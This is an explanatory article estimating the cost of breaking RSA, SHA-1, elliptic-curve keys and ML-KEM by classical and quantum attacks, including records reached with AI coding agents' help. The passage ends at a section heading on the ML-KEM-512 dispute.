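Cryptographers have to extrapolate to estimate the work needed to break keys that are too large to attack in practice. In *Large-scale computations for PKC*, Thomé (2024) lists the usual approaches as scaling up known computations with a complexity formula, simulating the attack, and improving the software to see how far it can go. The table below applies the L(1.923) formula for the number field sieve to the main records, ignoring its correction term. Some record names give the number of decimal digits and others the number of bits.

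| Number | Bits | Factored | Work by formula (RSA-768 = 1) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | 1 | 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | 2.2 | 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 6 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 16 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | 41 | 30 GPU-years |

RSA-240 should have been about twice as hard to factor as RSA-768 but took less than half the computing time, because processors and software had both improved in the ten years between them. The RSA-240 team also set a record for discrete logarithms modulo a 795-bit prime. Schneier (2019), in *RSA-240 Factored*, quotes their total for both computations as roughly 4,000 core-years. On the same hardware, the discrete-logarithm computation took 25% less time than the previous record, for a 768-bit prime, although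 the formula for estimating difficulty predicted it would be 2.25 times as hard. Better software and choice of parameters therefore gave a threefold gain.

The factoring of RSA-250 followed within three months and used tens of thousands of machines. Of the 2,700 core-years it took, about 2,450 went on sieving (the search for relations) and 250 on the matrix step, according to the announcement in Schneier (2020), *RSA-250 Factored*.

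The record then stood for six years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. According to his technical account, which kjfriedo summarises in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu ran the number field sieve on GPUs. He started from CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the previous two records, and rewrote and tuned it with help from Cognition's AI coding agents. The computation found 8.3 billion distinct relations and solved a matrix with 656 million rows. It took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving and 467 for the matrix. Lu put the cost at about $414,000 at market prices, though he used spare capacity.

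Lu estimated that he had made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best previous public work. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that he would expect factoring RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. With the 2020 software and processors, that would be about 8,100 core-years, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of about 600 cores.

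The saving in dollars depends on the price of a core-hour. At 5 cents, a typical price for a rented server, sieving the old way would have cost about $3.2 million, ten times Lu's figure. At 1 cent, it would have cost only twice Lu's figure. Lu used the same algorithm but changed both the hardware and the software, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the saving came from each.

Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes and says he found them with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs, and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The GPUs would otherwise have been idle, and Weis's post gives no price. At Lu's rate of about $84 per GPU-day, it would have cost roughly $930,000. By the formula, RSA-896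 is 2.6 times as hard to factor as RSA-260. It took 2.2 times as much GPU time, about what one would expect from the same algorithm with similar engineering.

Security level alone does not determine the price of an attack. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts an 862-bit RSA key at a security level of 74 bits. Lu's $414,000 is close to the estimated cost of computing 2⁸⁰ hashes on Bitcoin mining machines, although 2⁸⁰ is 64 times 2⁷⁴. The mining machines do more operations per dollar partly because they use chips built for a single task, while Lu used general-purpose GPUs.

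### What the records mean for 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys

By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. Factoring one would take 900 GPU-years and cost about $28 million at Lu's rate. An organisation with 10,000 suitable GPUs could do it in about five weeks if the work divided perfectly. The matrix step would not divide that well because the processors have to exchange data throughout, so the real time and cost could be considerably higher. Even so, a large AI company or a government could probably afford the attack today with known methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents have since found ways to reduce the cost.

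*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, calculates that a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard to factor as RSA-896. At Lu's rate, factoring one would cost about $30 quadrillion, nearly 300 times the yearly output of the world economy. The website warns that the formula leaves out smaller terms and memory limits, but even a thousandfold error would leave the attack out of reach. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also judges that ordinary computers cannot break 2,048-bit keys. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, found that RSA was unaffected by the paper behind the rumours in late November that AI had broken it.

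All these figures are based on the assumption that the attacker has to factor the key and that the number field sieve remains the best way to do it. A system that uses RSA carelessly may be easier to attack. In September 2026, researchers published an attack that needs less computing power to break "textbook" RSA, which omits the usual message padding. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the attack as within reach of states but not yet very practical.

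### Forecasts of when a key would fall

Several researchers predicted dates for 1,024-bit factorization, and the dates they gave have passed. Around 2000 Richard Brent fitted a line to past records, which gave the year in which a D-digit number would fall as

13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6.

For RSA-768, which has 232 digits, the formula gives 2010, and the number was factored in December 2009. The formula's later predictions were much too early: 2012 for RSA-250, 2013 for RSA-260 and 2018 for a 1,024-bit number. The RSA-768 team expected an academic effort like theirs to factor a 1,024-bit number well within the following decade. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) had already called 1,024-bit keys "the next hurdle" after researchers factored a 307-digit number in 11 months. But that number's special form made it much easier to factor than an RSA key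 of the same length.

These forecasts failed largely because forecasters assumed that somebody would keep running larger computations, but the 2019 record took fewer core-years than the 2009 one. Estimates of the work required were more accurate. The formula predicts a 2.7-fold increase in work from RSA-240 to RSA-250, and the computing time roughly tripled.

The forecast by Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul proved cautious. Their assumptions about hardware, budgets and mathematics together imply that the amount of factoring an attacker could do would double about 39 times between 1999 and 2026. In the public records, the work grew 250,000-fold from RSA-155 to RSA-896, or 18 doublings. Users who followed their advice got longer keys than the public records required, though secret attacks may be further ahead.

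### SHA-1

SHA-1 produces a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision by generic methods takes about 2⁸⁰ hash computations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack they estimated would take 2⁶⁹, and later researchers improved it.

In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel estimated the price of a collision, starting from an attack by Marc Stevens that would take about 2⁶⁰ hash computations. Walker assumed that computing would become four times cheaper every three years. His estimate was $2.8 million for 2012, $700,000 for 2015, $173,000 for 2018 and $43,000 for 2021.

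In February 2017, Stevens and colleagues at Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, produced the first SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same digest. The attack took about 6,500 core-years on ordinary processors and 110 GPU-years, equivalent in total to about 2^63.1 hash computations. That was nearly nine times as many as Walker had assumed.

The team priced the second phase on Amazon's rented servers at $560,000. With the same hardware and algorithm, it would cost only $110,000 at spot prices, which apply to spare capacity that Amazon can take back at short notice. The often-quoted $110,000 leaves out the first phase, which would have cost another $570,000 even at 1 cent per core-hour. Walker's figure for 2018 was therefore several times too low for the attack as the team carried it out.

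A collision of this kind is hard to exploit because both files must begin with the same data. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as the names of two people, and computes endings that make the digests match. In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin announced the first one for SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They used it to make two encryption keys with different owners' names, so that a signature certifying one also certified the other.

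Leurent and Peyrin rented 900 gaming GPUs for two months and paid about $75,000, or $42 per card per month. They estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000, because they had lost some time to preparation and rental prices had fallen. They improved the algorithm, which cut the work for a chosen-prefix collision by a factor of 13, from 2^67.1 to 2^63.4. They also cut the work for an ordinary collision by a factor of 11. That brought its estimated price to $11,000, about a quarter of Walker's forecast for the following year.

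## What can an adversary with a quantum computer do?

The attacks described so far run on ordinary computers. A quantum computer would let the adversary run algorithms that ordinary computers have no known way to simulate efficiently. It would hardly help against AES, but it would make RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography breakable in days or minutes.

Cryptographers define security against a quantum adversary by letting it run any polynomial-time quantum algorithm and keeping the rest of the attack game unchanged. The users still have classical computers, so the encryption oracle takes classical messages.

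Security proofs need rechecking under the new definition. The reduction for the stretched pad still works, because it runs the adversary only once and doesn't depend on what kind of computer the adversary uses. The proofs for full-domain hash are harder to adapt, because a quantum forger can hash a superposition of all messages in a single query, so the inverter can no longer pick one query and plant its number y there. Cryptographers have found other proofs for many such schemes, often with larger losses.

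### Shor's algorithm

A register of m quantum bits, or qubits, can be in a superposition of all 2ᵐ strings of m bits. Each string has an amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude is the probability that measuring the register yields that string. A measurement yields one string and destroys the superposition, so preparing a superposition of all possible keys and measuring it is no better than guessing. Quantum algorithms gain their advantage by making the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

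In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to do this for factoring. The steps below factor N = 21.

1. Pick a random g that shares no factor with N. The powers of g modulo N repeat with some period r. For g = 2 they are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then 2 again, so r is 6, but for a large N nobody can find r by listing the powers.
2. Put a register into an equal superposition of all numbers x from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1, where 2ᵐ is at least N². Here m = 9 is enough, giving 512 numbers.
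3. Compute gˣ modulo N in a second register and measure that register. If the result is 8, the first register now contains only the values of x that give 8, which are 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on. Measuring it now would reveal one of these numbers but not the spacing between them.
4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first register. This turns a pattern with spacing r into peaks at multiples of 2ᵐ/r, because the amplitudes nearly cancel everywhere else. Here 2ᵐ/r is 85.3, so a measurement will probably give 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 or 427.
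5. Divide the result by 2ᵐ and look for a close fraction with a denominator below N. For example, 427/512 is close to 5/6, so r is 6. An unlucky result such as 171, which is close to a third of 512, gives only a divisor of r, and the attacker tries again.
6. Since gʳ leaves remainder 1, N divides gʳ − 1, which equals (g^(r/2) − 1)(g^(r/2) + 1). Here the two brackets are 7 and 9. The greatest common divisors of 21 with 7 and with 9 are 7 and 3, the factors of 21.

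The last step fails if r is odd or if N divides the second bracket, but for an RSA modulus at least half the choices of g avoid both problems.

Most of the work is computing gˣ. For an n-bit N, x has about 2n bits, so repeated squaring needs about 2n multiplications. Each takes about n² gates by the schoolbook method, so the total grows as n³, which is polynomial. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gives an optimized count of 0.3n³ + 0.0005n³ log₂ n Toffoli gates, or about 2.6 billion for a 2,048-bit modulus. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and researchers count these gates because error correction makes them resource-intensive. Longer keys won't protect RSA, because doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work of Shor's algorithm by only about eight, compared with about a billion for the number field sieve.

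The same method finds discrete logarithms. On an elliptic curve with starting point P and public key Q = kP, the attacker computes aP + bQ for a superposition of all pairs (a, b). The result equals (a + kb)P, so it stays the same when a rises by k and b falls by 1, which is a period in two dimensions. The attacker then applies a Fourier transform to both registers and measures them, getting two numbers c and d with d = kc modulo the number of points. Dividing d by c gives k.

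No known quantum algorithm breaks the standard lattice schemes in this way.

### Grover's search and AES

AES has no known period for Shor's method to find, so a quantum attacker has to search for the key. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm searches K keys in about √K steps instead of K.

Grover's algorithm starts with every key at the same amplitude. Each iteration first flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude, which the computer can do by testing all the keys in superposition. It then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four keys, the amplitudes start at ½ each. After the flip they are ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼. Reflection turns the first three into 0 and the last into 1, so a measurement is certain to give the correct key. When the number of keys, K, is larger, each iteration adds only about 2/√K to the correct key's amplitude.

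Grover's algorithm needs about 2⁶⁴ iterations to find an AES-128 key, and each iteration can start only after the previous one finishes. At one microsecond per iteration, the search takes about 585,000 years.

Even that speed is optimistic. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google, allows about 15 microseconds for one Toffoli gate on a future superconducting machine. AES-128 has ten rounds that must run in order. If each round took only as long as one Toffoli gate, the search would take about 88 million years.

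Extra machines help less than they do in an ordinary key search. If M machines each take an equal share of the keys, each needs 2⁶⁴/√M iterations, so a hundred machines finish only ten times sooner. At a microsecond per iteration, finishing in one year would take about 3 × 10¹¹ quantum computers. Christof Zalka proved in the late 1990s that no other way of dividing up such a search does better, as long as the attack treats the cipher as a black box. An attacker who stops early, after a thousandth of the iterations, has only about a one in 400,000 chance of success.

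When NIST invited proposals for post-quantum schemes in 2016, it suggested limiting an attack's circuit depth, the number of gates it may run one after another. The suggested limits ranged from 2⁴⁰ gates, roughly what a quantum computer might run in a year, to 2⁹⁶, which might take atom-sized qubits a thousand years.

A depth limit D increases the total number of gates. Suppose the search is split among M machines, and one iteration uses G gates and has depth d. Each machine's depth is 2⁶⁴d/√M, so staying within the limit requires √M = 2⁶⁴d/D. Together, the machines use 2⁶⁴ × √M × G gates, which is 2¹²⁸dG/D. Halving the permitted depth therefore doubles the number of gates and quadruples the number of machines. NIST's 2022 figure for AES-128 was 2¹⁵⁷/D gates, or 2¹¹⁷ at a depth limit of 2⁴⁰, compared with 2¹⁴³ for an ordinary search. The quantum search still uses fewer gates, but each quantum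 gate occupies hundreds or thousands of qubits for many rounds of error correction.

Bitcoin mining is also a search by trial and error, and Babbush and colleagues consider it safe from Grover's algorithm.

### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom. Estimates usually assume that one gate in a thousand goes wrong, while Shor's algorithm needs billions of gates. Error correction therefore combines many physical qubits into one logical qubit that almost never fails.

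The best-understood method is the surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid and connects each one only to its nearest neighbours. A patch of distance d uses d² qubits to hold the data and d² − 1 to check for errors. Each round of checks is called a code cycle. An ordinary computer uses the results to work out which errors have occurred. Some later gates must wait for its answer, and this delay is called the reaction time. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, increasing the distance reduces the logical error rate exponentially.

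*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) shows how this determines the size of a machine. Gidney's version of the algorithm finds p + q, the sum of the two primes. Modulo N, g^((p−1)(q−1)) equals 1, so g^(N−1) equals g^(p+q−2). The exponent p + q − 2 has only about half as many bits as N, so computing it as a discrete logarithm needs a shorter register.

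Most of the logical qubits are idle at any given time. Gidney packs 1,280 of them into dense storage at 430 physical qubits each. Another 131 are in active use and take 1,352 each, at code distance 25. With about 170,000 more physical qubits for performing gates, the total is just under 900,000, which he rounds up to a million. The design allows each logical qubit one failure per 10¹⁵ cycles, which gives a 12-hour run a 93% chance of finishing without an error. The attack needs about nine good runs, so it takes five days, or a week with some slack.

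### Estimates for RSA-2048

Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues estimated in *Surface codes* (2012) that factoring an RSA modulus of about 2,000 bits would take a billion physical qubits about a day. In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025, Gidney reduced the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week.

These three figures are comparable because the last two make the same assumptions (a flat grid of qubits, an error rate of 0.1%, a code cycle of one microsecond and a reaction time of ten microseconds), and Gidney considers the 2012 assumptions close enough to plot alongside them. The thousandfold reduction therefore came from better algorithms and error correction, not from assuming better hardware. The 2025 savings came mainly from approximate arithmetic on small numbers, denser storage and a more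 efficient way of preparing the special states that Toffoli gates consume. Gidney saw no way to reduce the figure another tenfold without changing the physical assumptions.

The next reduction, in Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), did change them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* puts the requirement at under 100,000 qubits for about a month. It keeps Gidney's error rate and timings but replaces the surface code with codes that store several logical qubits in one block. Those codes need connections between distant qubits, so the estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier one of a million qubits. According to Babbush and colleagues, each qubit would need ten connections that do not fit on a flat chip, and nobody has yet shown an efficient way to interpret the error checks. Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, adds that the checks must be processed within ten microseconds,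 while even the fastest current decoders often take milliseconds.

Two lower estimates followed in October 2026. Iceberg Quantum, the company behind Pinnacle, announced an estimate of 72,000 qubits for 3.7 days but published no paper (Heffernan 2026, *Quantum Computing in November 2026*). Londe and colleagues (2026), mostly at the French company Alice & Bob, estimated about 23,000 qubits for 3.14 days in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. They use superconducting circuits designed to suppress bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of qubit error, so the error-correcting code has to correct only the other kind. Their main estimate assumes no bit-flips, which in practice means about one per qubit in 100 years. If a qubit flips about once an hour, the requirement rises to 45,000 qubits.

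### Estimates for 256-bit elliptic curves

NIST's table lists a 256-bit curve as equal in strength to 3,072-bit RSA, but the curve is far weaker against a quantum computer because its numbers are much shorter. Gidney estimates that factoring a 3,072-bit modulus takes about 19 billion Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking the curve Bitcoin uses takes either 70 million Toffoli gates with 1,450 logical qubits or 90 million with 1,200.

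Earlier algorithms needed much more. One from 2017 used 2,330 logical qubits and over 100 billion Toffoli gates. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that an algorithm of about that size finds a P-256 secret with probability at least two thirds.

From their counts, Babbush and colleagues estimate that the attack needs fewer than half a million physical qubits running for 18 to 23 minutes, under hardware assumptions like Gidney's. The first half of the computation depends only on the curve, so the attacker can do it before seeing the public key. The remaining half takes about nine minutes with the faster circuit. A Bitcoin payment reveals the sender's public key and takes about ten minutes on average to be confirmed, so an attacker might have time to find the private key and redirect the money.

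The Google team kept its circuits secret, arguing that criminals could use them. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof that lets anyone verify, without seeing the circuit, that a circuit of the stated size gives correct results on 9,000 random inputs. Soon afterwards, in June 2026, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) openly described circuits that *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists as needing comparable resources.

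The company Oratomic published a very different estimate on the same day as Google. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider running Google's circuits on atoms held by laser beams. The lasers can move the atoms so that distant qubits interact, which makes much denser codes possible. One memory block stores 1,224 logical qubits in 5,913 atoms, or fewer than five atoms per logical qubit. The machine would be slower, however, because a code cycle takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on a superconducting chip.

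The attack would take almost three years with about 10,000 atoms. With about 26,000, it could take ten days, but only if the machine can perform many logical gates in parallel. The physicist Maria Violaris says in Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* that the smaller design mostly combines abilities that laboratories have shown separately, while the faster one relies on more speculative assumptions. Cain and colleagues call their estimates for the faster design preliminary.

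In September 2026, the company IonQ estimated that each attempt would take 25.7 days with 19,397 trapped ions, as Heffernan reports. Londe and colleagues estimate one hour with at most 30,000 of their bit-flip-resistant qubits.

### Qubits multiplied by time

The table gives the number of qubits multiplied by the time the attack occupies them, because a qubit count alone leaves out that time. Area-time cost corrects the same omission for ordinary computers.

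| Key | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | about 1 day | about 1 billion |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 7 million |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, 2026 | 100,000 | 1 month | 3 million |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 10 million |
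| RSA-2048 | Londe and colleagues, 2026 | 23,000 | 3.14 days | 70,000 |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 500,000 | 18 minutes | 6,000 |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, smallest | 10,000 | almost 3 years | 10 million |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, fastest | 26,000 | 10 days | 260,000 |
| 256-bit curve | IonQ, 2026 | 19,397 | 25.7 days | 500,000 |
| 256-bit curve | Londe and colleagues, 2026 | 30,000 | 1 hour | 1,250 |

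Between 2019 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of more than 20, but the number of qubit-days fell by only about a third. Most of Gidney's reduction in qubits came from letting the computation run longer. This still helps the attacker, because the difficulty at present is building a large enough machine, and a week is not long to wait for a valuable key.

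Gidney's estimate and Google's assume similar hardware, so they also allow a fair comparison between the two kinds of key. Breaking the elliptic-curve key takes about half as many qubits and one four-hundredth of the time.

Oratomic's fastest design uses about 40 times as many qubit-days as Google's, entirely because its clock is slower. If time is measured in code cycles instead of days, it uses only about 1/24 as many qubit-cycles, so atom-based computers would become much more dangerous if engineers could speed them up. At present speeds, they could attack keys that stay exposed for weeks, but they would be too slow to attack a Bitcoin payment in progress.

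### Existing machines and forecasts

No existing machine comes close to these requirements. Heffernan's list of computers in service in November 2026 includes Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 qubits, and an IBM Nighthawk processor, with 120. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) mentions chips and atom arrays with 1,100 to 1,200 physical qubits, and experiments with 48 to 96 logical qubits. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not computed with them. According to Cain and colleagues, the largest fault-tolerant operations on atom arrays have used about 500 atoms.

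The logical qubits in these experiments are also far less reliable than an attack requires. In 2024 Google's Willow chip stored a distance-7 logical qubit that failed about once in 700 cycles, and each increase of two in the distance cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.14. If that trend continued, a distance-25 qubit would fail about once in 660,000 cycles, whereas Gidney's attack allows one failure in 10¹⁵. An attacker would therefore need better physical qubits as well as many more of them. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney also assumes a grid with no defective qubits.

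IBM and Quantinuum plan to have fault-tolerant machines in 2029. In 2025, IBM planned for its machine to have 200 logical qubits, a sixth of what Google's smaller circuit needs, so meeting that target would not by itself threaten elliptic curves. Many of the lowest estimates come from companies that want to build the hardware, including IonQ, Oratomic and Alice & Bob, which have an interest in showing that a useful machine is near.

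Independent physicists are reluctant to name a date. Andersen and Greplova (2026) argue in *Expert commentary* that the two leading approaches face different obstacles, since chip-based machines must grow from a few hundred qubits to the required number, while atom-based machines mainly need more speed, stability and control. Violaris says that feasibility is hard to judge because it depends on how difficult scaling up is. The Google researchers warn against extrapolating from the size of today's processors, because they expect progress to come in jumps as engineers overcome particular barriers. If they are right, a small machine in 2028 would be weak evidence that RSA will be safe in 2032.

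An attacker can record messages today and decrypt them once a large enough quantum computer exists, so its arrival date already matters. Google has set 2029 as its internal deadline for moving its major systems to post-quantum cryptography. Gidney, who works at Google, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. He still supported phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030 because he preferred that security not depend on slow progress in quantum computing.

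## How strong are the lattice schemes that replace RSA?

The main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Published estimates of the work needed to break the smallest version of ML-KEM range from about 2¹³⁹ to 2¹⁵¹ gates, while an AES-128 key search takes about 2¹⁴³. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic released in November 2026 has weakened an assumption behind these figures but has not changed them.

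### Learning with errors

Both schemes rely on learning with errors, a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Ngo, in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, gives a small example with two secret numbers and arithmetic modulo 11:

5s₁ + 2s₂ = 5
s₁ − 3s₂ = 4
4s₁ + 7s₂ = 7

Ordinary algebra gives s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3. Adding small errors of 1, 0 and −1 to the right-hand sides means the attacker sees 6, 4 and 6. Solving the first two equations as if they were exact gives s₁ = 8 and s₂ = 5, and the third equation is then off by 5, the largest possible difference modulo 11. Elimination fails because it multiplies and adds the errors until they are as large as the modulus.

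With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 121 pairs. Five of them fit every equation to within 1, so the attacker would need a few more equations to identify the secret. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has 512 unknowns and works modulo 3,329, with secrets and errors between −3 and 3. Trying every secret would take about 2¹⁴³⁷ guesses.

To turn the problem into encryption, the receiver publishes a table of random coefficients A and the noisy results t = As + e. The sender picks its own small secret r and computes u = Aᵀr + e₁ and v = t·r + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are fresh small errors. To send a 1, the sender adds half the modulus to v. The receiver then computes v − s·u. The large terms cancel, leaving e·r + e₂ − s·e₁, plus half the modulus if the bit was 1. Since the errors are small, the result is close to 0 if the bit was 0 and close to 1,665 if it was 1.

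An ML-DSA public key has the same form, and a signature proves that the signer knows the small secrets. A forger can also try to solve a related problem, finding small numbers that satisfy a set of exact equations.

### The module version

ML-KEM and ML-DSA replace each number in these equations with a polynomial with 256 coefficients. Polynomials multiply in the usual way, except that x²⁵⁶ becomes −1. In a smaller example with x² = −1, multiplying the secret s₁ + s₂x by 5 + 2x gives 5s₁ − 2s₂ as the constant term and 2s₁ + 5s₂ as the coefficient of x. The numbers 5 and 2 determine both expressions, whereas two unrelated expressions would need four numbers.

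The secret consists of k polynomials with n coefficients each, where k is called the rank and n the degree. ML-KEM always uses n = 256, with k = 2, 3 or 4. ML-KEM-512 uses k = 2, so it has 2 × 256 = 512 unknowns. Four polynomials, or 1,024 numbers, describe its table A, which would otherwise have 262,144 independent entries. One polynomial v can also carry 256 message bits. FrodoKEM, which lacks this polynomial structure, has public keys of at least 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512.

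The lattice's structure gives an attacker something extra to exploit, but the most practical attacks don't use it, as Ryan explains. The usual estimates therefore assume that a structured lattice is as hard to attack as a generic one of the same size.

### The block size

The standard attack turns the equations into a lattice problem. The whole-number vectors (x, y, z) for which x + Ay equals zt modulo 3,329 form a lattice. One of them is (e, s, 1), and an attacker who finds it has the key. For ML-KEM-512 the lattice has 512 + 512 + 1 = 1,025 dimensions. The shortest vector in a typical lattice of this size would be about 445 long, but (e, s, 1) is only about 39 long.

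Lattice reduction searches for such vectors. It starts with a basis, a set of long vectors whose whole-number combinations make up the lattice, and gradually shortens them. The usual algorithm, BKZ, takes b neighbouring basis vectors at a time, finds the shortest vector in the b-dimensional lattice they define, inserts it into the basis and repeats the step on the next block. A larger block size b produces shorter vectors, but the time each search takes grows exponentially with b.

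The attack should succeed once

σ√b ≤ δ^(2b−d−1) × q^(m/d),

where σ is the typical size of a secret or error coefficient, m the number of equations, d the dimension and q the modulus. The left side is the expected length of the part of (e, s, 1) that lies in the last block. The right side is the length of the shortest vector that the block would otherwise contain. The factor δ measures how good the reduced basis is:

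δ = ((πb)^(1/b) × b/(2πe))^(1/(2b−2)),

with e here the constant 2.718. For ML-KEM-512, σ is about 1.22. At b = 405 the left side is 24.65 and the right side 24.54, so the attack just fails. At b = 406 they are 24.68 and 24.77, so it succeeds.

### Sieving

The best method known for searching a block is sieving, which starts with a list of lattice vectors of similar length. The difference between two lattice vectors is also in the lattice, and is shorter than both if the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. Two random vectors in b dimensions are within 60 degrees of each other with probability about (3/4)^(b/2). The list therefore needs about (4/3)^(b/2), or 2^(0.2075b), vectors to contain enough close pairs. Repeating the process on the differences gives shorter and shorter vectors.

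Comparing every pair would take 2^(0.415b) steps. A method from 2016 sorts the vectors by rough direction and compares only those that point the same way, which reduces the work to about 2^(0.292b). Elena Kirshanova and Thijs Laarhoven proved in 2021 that no sorting method of this general kind can lower the exponent below 0.292.

With b = 406, one search takes about 2^118.6 steps (usually rounded down to 2¹¹⁸) and stores about 2⁸⁴ vectors. A quantum computer that could look up those vectors in superposition would reduce the exponent to about 0.265b, or about 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

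These searches are far larger than any that researchers have completed. In 2021 Léo Ducas, Marc Stevens and Wessel van Woerden found a very short vector in a 180-dimensional lattice in 51.6 days, using four GPUs and 1.5 terabytes of memory. By the formulas above, a 406-dimensional search would take about 2⁶⁶ times as long, or about 10¹⁹ years on the same machine, and would need about 2⁴⁷ times as much memory.

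### From steps to gates

The figure of 2¹¹⁸ is deliberately low. It covers only one of the many searches BKZ needs and counts each comparison of long vectors as one step. Key search on AES-128 takes 2¹²⁸ steps by a similar count, but a trial encryption and a vector comparison take different amounts of work, so NIST compares the attacks by gate count.

NIST sorts post-quantum schemes into five security categories. A scheme belongs in category 1, 3 or 5 if breaking it takes at least as many resources as finding an AES key of 128, 192 or 256 bits, which NIST estimates at 2¹⁴³, 2²⁰⁷ and 2²⁷² gates. For categories 2 and 4, the benchmark is finding a collision in the hash functions SHA-256 and SHA-384. The three versions of ML-KEM are meant for categories 1, 3 and 5, and those of ML-DSA for 2, 3 and 5.

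ML-KEM was called Kyber before NIST standardised it. Its designers estimated that attacking the smallest version takes 2^151.5 gates. A shortcut lets the attacker sieve in 375 dimensions, where one search takes about 2^137 gates. The attack repeats this search at about 600 positions in the basis, and the smaller sieves that lead up to each search multiply the work by about 30. The designers warned that the cost could be between 2^135 and 2^165 gates because several parts of the calculation were uncertain. The lower end of that range is below the threshold for NIST's security category 1.

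### Dual attacks

Another attack combines the equations so that the secret cancels out. In the small example, the first equation minus twice the second plus twice the third has coefficients 11 and 22, which are both 0 modulo 11. The right-hand sides combine to 6 − 8 + 12 = 10, which is −1 modulo 11, and this must equal the same combination of the errors. Random right-hand sides would make all 11 results equally likely, but small errors make results near 0 more common. An attacker who gathers enough of these combinations can guess part of the secret, subtract its contribution, and check whether the results still cluster near 0. The attacker finds the combinations by lattice reduction, and their multipliers must be small so that the combined errors stay small.

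In 2022 MATZOV, a unit of the Israeli military, published an improved dual attack whose estimated cost fell below NIST's thresholds for all three versions of Kyber. The analysis assumed that the scores of different guesses were independent. In 2023 Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed that this assumption contradicts well-tested predictions at the relevant sizes, and that wrong guesses score well far more often than MATZOV supposed. They concluded that the attack was probably much less likely to succeed than MATZOV claimed.

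Kévin Carrier and colleagues repaired the attack in 2025 so that it does not need the independence assumption, and they checked the new analysis with experiments. They estimated that the repaired attack needs close to the amount of computation MATZOV had claimed.

| | Block size | Sieve steps | Designers' gate count | Carrier and colleagues' gate count | AES search, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
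| ML-KEM-512 | 406 | 2^118.6 | 2^151.5 | 2^139.5 | 2¹⁴³ |
| ML-KEM-768 | 624 | 2^182.2 | 2^215.1 | 2^195.1 | 2²⁰⁷ |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 874 | 2^255.2 | 2^287.3 | 2^259.7 | 2²⁷² |

Both gate counts for ML-KEM treat access to memory as free.

### The dispute over ML-KEM-512

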